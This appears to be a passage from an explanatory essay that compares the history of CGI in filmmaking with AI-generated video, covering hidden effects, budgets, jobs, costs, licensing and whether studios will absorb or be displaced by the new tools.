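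People who say that AI video always looks like AI can make the same error, as can people who argue the other way by collecting examples of effects that nobody spotted. Ussing's videos show that CGI can be invisible, but they can't show how often it is, because they are a collection of successes.

Studios have encouraged the error because they don't want viewers to doubt a star's performance. Florian Gellinger, who runs an effects company, told Hogg that suggesting a performance wasn't entirely real would damage the actor's marketing power. Studios' claims about how their films were made are often literally true. The Observer's *Studios are lying to you about CGI* (April 2026) complained about a director who had said his film used no green screens. Artists had still done what green screens are used for, cutting the actors out of many shots and replacing the backgrounds.

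Bad CGI is still made, even though the tools are far better than they were for Davy Jones. Defector's *Inside Hollywood's Visual Effects Crisis* reports that producers have an abbreviation, CBB, for work they approve although it "Could Be Better". Allen Maris, an effects executive, told Hogg that the most problematic shots were ones that changed at the last minute or reached the effects company too late. The flaws in such shots are due more to the schedule than to the limits of the technology. Better video models won't remove that problem if producers respond by allowing less time.

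### What CGI did to budgets and jobs

Industrial Light & Magic was nearly two decades old when *Jurassic Park* convinced the rest of the industry of the value of computer-generated imagery (CGI). Today, nearly every film contains some CGI, according to Smithsonian magazine. McKinsey concludes that most of the value from innovations like CGI went to large companies that could afford to invest, and that average Hollywood blockbuster budgets have risen by 30% over the past two decades.

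US consumer prices rose by more than half over the same period, so if the 30% isn't adjusted for inflation, blockbusters became cheaper in real terms. Stars, marketing rivalry and the streaming boom also affected budgets. Still, the cost of a blockbuster didn't come close to collapsing over two decades of better and faster CGI. Studios used the technology to make films they couldn't have made before.

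Some older crafts shrank. When the stop-motion animator Phil Tippett saw the computer-generated test for *Jurassic Park*, he said "I think I'm extinct", according to Den of Geek, and Spielberg put the line in the film. But Tippett's team kept their jobs on the production. A colleague built a jointed model with sensors so that the animators could pose it by hand and send the movement to the computer, and others retrained as computer animators. They still had rare knowledge of how animals move. Fewer of the skills used to build miniature ships or paint on glass transferred to computer work.

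On effects-heavy films, new work more than replaced the old, judging by two examples. *Terminator 2* needed about 35 people for its digital shots. On *Dead Man's Chest*, Robertson mentions 13 modellers, 16 people matching camera movements, 36 technical directors and an average of 65 compositors. That makes 130 people, nearly four times as many as on *Terminator 2*, without counting the animators. They handled more than 20 times as many shots, so the labour per shot had fallen to about a fifth, but employment grew because studios wanted so many more shots. The comparison is rough because the shots and schedules were different.

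Effects jobs weren't always in Hollywood. The inking for *Tron* was done in Taiwan, and ILM later recruited from Europe, New Zealand and Canada for *Terminator 2* while more than doubling its computer graphics department. The effects industry is now spread across the world. According to Defector, artists often move to follow the work. The Visual Effects Society has more than 5,000 members in over 45 countries, so the profession has become large, but a carpenter in Los Angeles would have shared little of its growth.

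### Whether generated video will follow the same course

Early CGI was also difficult to direct. Muren complained in 1991 that a physical model was easy to repaint or redesign, whereas with computer graphics the first version might be 90% of what you would ever get, and "to make a change is a big deal". Creators using Seedance in 2026 have a similar complaint. CGI artists eventually got precise control, so today's complaints about generated video aren't good evidence of a permanent limit. But those artists always had a 3D scene to adjust, and the most promising remedy for video models, giving them a plain 3D mock-up to follow, borrows that from CGI. This supports the view that Hollywood will absorb generated video rather than be displaced by it, because the people who are best at building those mock-ups already work for the studios' effects suppliers.

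CGI was once a reason to see *Jurassic Park*, but the term later became almost an insult, and studios responded by hiding CGI while using more of it than ever. The critic Peter Howell told Hogg that moviegoers admire CGI when it is done well and hate it when it is done poorly. If they treat generated video the same way, studios can use it without publicizing it and promote their stunts instead. The comparison is imperfect because people in labeling experiments rated work lower when it was labeled as AI-made, even though it was identical to the version labeled as human-made, and European law now requires some disclosure that was never required for CGI. The hostility also came sooner, since viewers enjoyed digital dinosaurs for years before tiring of them, while AI video drew criticism before it had produced a hit.

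Generated video is improving faster than CGI did. CGI took 11 years to get from *Tron* to *Jurassic Park* and another 13 to get to Davy Jones in *Pirates of the Caribbean: Dead Man's Chest*. Generated faces were still a known weakness in early 2025, but by the next year one model's clips of people talking nearly passed for real. Workers and studios therefore have much less time to adjust, which favours displacement. However, some of the delay with CGI came from steps that better models won't entirely shorten: companies had to hire and train people, directors had to trust the results, and producers had to learn how to schedule the work.

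*Final Fantasy* cost roughly $1.4 million a minute over its running time of about 99 minutes, while Higgsfield's figures for *Hell Grind* come to about $5,300 a minute. The films are hardly equals, and *Hell Grind*'s total leaves out years of development, but a gap of more than 250 times would remain large even after substantial corrections. CGI was at first the most expensive way to make a picture, so it was worth using only where nothing else would do. Producers can consider generated video for a shot of two people in a café as well as for a dragon, because it began as one of the cheapest methods. Its low cost is one of the strongest arguments for displacement, at least of production methods.

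For most of its history, high-quality CGI needed a company full of specialists. McKinsey thinks AI may be the first technology to make higher production values possible outside the large studios, if the tools improve enough. That would favour displacement. CGI does offer one precedent for a successful outsider. People in the industry regarded computer animation as a niche until Pixar grew into one of the largest animation studios. Pixar helped to displace most hand-drawn feature animation in Hollywood, and Disney, the biggest of the old studios, bought the company in 2006.

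The animators of *Jurassic Park* studied elephants, rhinos, Komodo dragons and ostriches to work out how a dinosaur might walk, and didn't need a rival's film library. When ILM recreated Peter Cushing, his estate gave permission. CGI therefore has no equivalent of the lawsuits over training video models, and we can't use its history to predict what happens if a developer loses one. Expensive licences would probably help the studios absorb generated video, because they could afford the licences and own much of the footage. If the developers win, people outside the studios will keep their cheap tools.

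The comparison between CGI and generated video is weakest on faces. CGI artists learned to render metal first, then animals, then people, because they had to build every visual cue and a face has so many. Video models are trained on footage full of people, and they could produce a plausible face before they could keep the number of windows on a train constant. So the history of CGI doesn't imply that actors are safe for another 25 years, though it does suggest that a face which passes for a few seconds can fail over a whole performance, as Cushing's did for some viewers.

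Effects jobs may not grow again either. Studios were able to increase the number of digital shots in a film from about 50 to more than 2,000, which kept artists busy even as each shot took less work. There is little room left to add more. James Cameron told Hogg that "not one second" of the three-hour *Avatar: The Way of Water* is free of visual effects. If generated video cuts the labour in each shot to a fifth again, effects artists will keep their jobs only if studios make far more films or find a reason to put five times as much into every shot.
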